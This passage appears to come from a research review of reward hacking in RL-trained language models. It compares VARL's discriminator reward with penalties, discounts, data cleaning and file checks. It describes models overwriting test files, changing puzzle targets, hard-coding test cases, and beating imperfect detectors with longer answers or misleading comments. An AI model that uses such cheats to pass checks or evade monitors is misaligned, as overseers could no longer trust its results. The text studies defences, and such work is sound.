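Suppose the discriminator gives 0.5 to any attempt that looks honest, whether or not it solves the puzzle, and 0.05 to a cheat. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt at two levels of skill.

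| Reward | Honest, 20% solved | Honest, 60% solved | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result × score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Test result + score | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

If the rewards are multiplied, honest attempts get a higher average reward from the start than cheating does. If they are added, this is true only once the policy solves more than 55% of the puzzles, and a policy that starts at 20% would learn to cheat long before reaching that level.

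The product also has a weakness on puzzles that the policy can't solve, where every honest attempt earns 0 and a cheat earns 0.05. If one of eight candidates cheats and the other seven fail, the cheat has the highest reward in its group, so the update makes it more likely. The effect is small because VARL's version of GRPO only subtracts the group's average. Versions that also divide by the standard deviation would reinforce the cheat as strongly as a single correct answer among seven failures, because the division removes the difference between rewards of 0.05 and 1. VARL's protection may therefore depend on an algorithmic detail that Damani and colleagues adopted for other reasons.

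A second experiment also favours multiplying the reward by a discount over subtracting a penalty. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the test function. Instead of using a discriminator, they scored each output from the model's internal activations, after calibrating the score on pairs of sentences with and without shortcut-taking. They lowered the reward of any output that scored above its group's average. For Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with four billion parameters, the hack rate was 99.9% without the method, 64.8% with the penalty and 24.9% with the discount.

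The discount worked well only at high strength. At a strength of 1, a passing output with a high shortcut score kept up to half of its reward, and the hack rate was still 84.0%. At a strength of 2, where the hack rate was 24.9%, the formula makes the reward for such an output negative. VARL's reward can't go below zero, so its discriminator must have scored cheats very low for much of the run, or the policy must have stopped sampling them.

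### Why cheating fell below the level in the demonstrations

A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would cheat in 10% of its passing outputs. VARL's policy solved 60% of the puzzles honestly, so that would be about 7% of all its outputs. The observed rate was 1%, which is welcome but lower than successful imitation would produce. At that rate, the best possible discriminator would score a cheat at 0.86 and an honest answer at 0.48, which should have pushed cheating back up.

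The replay buffer probably delayed this by keeping the burst of cheating around step 30 in the discriminator's training data. With current cheating at 1%, cheats would score below honest answers if they made up more than about 18% of the policy's passing outputs over the whole run. But if the burst lasted ten steps and half of the passing outputs during it were cheats, the share of cheats would fall below 18% within about 20 more steps. One pass over 15,000 examples takes about 117 steps, so the buffer can't easily explain the rest of the run.

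The rule that stops discriminator updates at 80% accuracy could account for more of it. If the discriminator could tell o4-mini's files from the policy's in some other way, such as by the form of the expressions, its accuracy might have stayed above 80%. It would then have stopped learning and continued to give cheats the same low score as during the burst. The learning rate was also low, and at a hack rate of 1% only about one group in 13 contains a cheat for the update to reinforce.

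Damani and colleagues don't report how the discriminator scored cheats over time. Those scores would help to distinguish between these explanations. If any of them is right, the 1% cheating rate probably depends on the training settings and the length of the run, and a longer run could bring cheating back towards 7%.

In Wu and Tang's own runs without any safeguard, the models stopped cheating and later resumed. They tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but their own solutions failed the new checks. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, they went back to solving problems. When that earned little reward, they returned to cheating, this time by writing tests that only printed results and could not fail. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving the problems and did not return to cheating.

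VARL's policy learned to solve most of its puzzles, so it resembles the Phi-4-mini runs on easy problems. In the example above, a policy that can solve only 5% of its tasks would earn an average of 0.025 for an honest attempt and 0.05 for a cheat, so the product would also favour cheating. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking.

### Cheats that look like ordinary code

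An honest output on Countdown-Code contains an exact copy of `test.py`, so a discriminator can notice `return True` in its place without understanding arithmetic. The other cheat, changing the target, is much harder to detect. Damani and colleagues say the discriminator received only the returned files. If so, a file with a changed target would look like any other solved puzzle.

VARL's measurements might also miss cases where the policy changes the puzzle's target. VARL computes the true reward by running the policy's own `solution.py`, which contains the target, against the original test. Khalifa and colleagues instead compare the answer with the original puzzle. This difference could matter because when they trained VARL's model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without demonstrations, it cheated in about 60% of its outputs, always by changing the target.

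There are two reasons to doubt that this happened under VARL. First, fine-tuning on demonstrations that override the test seems to teach that particular cheat, and Khalifa's 7B model used it almost exclusively. Second, VARL's accuracy of 60% nearly matched that of the policy Damani and colleagues trained directly on their true reward. If changing the target had worked and that policy had discovered it, training would have reinforced it, and the policy's accuracy should probably have been much higher. Comparing the returned numbers with the original ones would easily settle the question.

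In ordinary programming, a policy can cheat without touching the tests at all. The buggy `moving_average` fails the test on `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and one added line gets it past:

```python
if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]: return [1.5, 2.5, 3.5]
```

A similar line for the one-value list would make the function pass all three of its tests. Khalifa and colleagues saw policies do this on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, after training on Countdown-Code. One policy returned the expected sum for each of two lists in the visible tests and 0 for everything else. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. A language-model monitor did the flagging, and it agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators.

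A discriminator trained on bug fixes might reward such a line, because it is a small edit. People also add special cases for legitimate reasons, such as handling an empty list. If 3% of human fixes and 3% of the policy's contain a special case, a discriminator that can't tell legitimate special cases from cheats gives both kinds a score of 0.5. The policy could then replace all of its legitimate special cases with cheats without losing any reward. Larger projects allow subtler cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) describes coding agents that build each feature separately, so that every feature passes its own test but the features don't work together.

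Current language models often miss cheats that can only be recognized by understanding the code's purpose. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 synthetic coding sessions, about half of which contained a cheat, for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several. The detectors had no special training, so a discriminator might do better. The gain from comparison suggests that a discriminator should see the policy's whole group of candidates at once, whereas VARL's scores them separately.

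### Other ways to stop the cheating

On Countdown-Code, a trainer could discard the returned `test.py` and run the original. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method, and it is also simpler than using a discriminator. If the policy must have access to the tests, a program can compare the returned files with the originals. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this would catch both kinds of cheating in Countdown-Code.

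The experiments in the table use different models, tasks and measures, so the rates give only a rough idea of how well each method works.

| Method | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 3B | over 96% | 1% | mostly honest demonstrations |
| Removing cheats from fine-tuning data (Khalifa and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 96% | near 0 | one exact check of each demonstration |
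| Penalty for tampering (Khalifa and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 96% | under 20% | a comparison of files |
| Multiplied discount (Wu and Tang) | Phi-4-mini, 4B | 99.9% | 24.9% | access to internal activations |
| Penalty from a language-model judge (Wu and Tang) | Phi-4-mini, 4B | 99.9% | 31.6% | a general instruction to look for cheating |

Cleaning the data also gave the highest accuracy in Khalifa and colleagues' comparison, about 78%. This suggests removing the 10% of demonstrations that cheat before fine-tuning in VARL's experiment. That might not have been enough by itself, since the 3B model learned to change the target without seeing any demonstrations. But the discriminator would then have compared the model's output with examples free of cheating, so a model that imitated them exactly would never cheat.

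Telling the policy not to cheat was less successful. Khalifa and colleagues tried two wordings of a warning in the prompt. Cheating fell quickly, but with the stricter wording the policy stopped solving puzzles altogether.

The main advantage of a discriminator is that the trainer doesn't have to describe the cheat in advance. A file comparison catches only tampering, and a penalty based on an exact check requires correct answers for every training problem. A discriminator requires only demonstrations in which the cheat is rare, and it could in principle respond to a loophole the trainer hasn't noticed. Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator no definition of cheating, so their result is more impressive than the simple task suggests.

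A policy can learn to get past an imperfect detector. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a test function that it could overwrite. Without a safeguard, it cheated 79% of the time. A penalty based on an exact check for cheating reduced this to about 0%, as did one based on a probe of the model's activations that was right only about 80% of the time. With an artificial detector that was right 90% of the time, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points on average during training. In one run the policy wrote much longer answers, on which the language-model judge did worse, and in another it seemed to add more misleading comments.

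Unlike a fixed detector, a co-trained discriminator could learn to recognise these tricks. But the variation between runs is a reason to be cautious about VARL's 1%, because Damani and colleagues don't mention repeating the Countdown-Code experiment.
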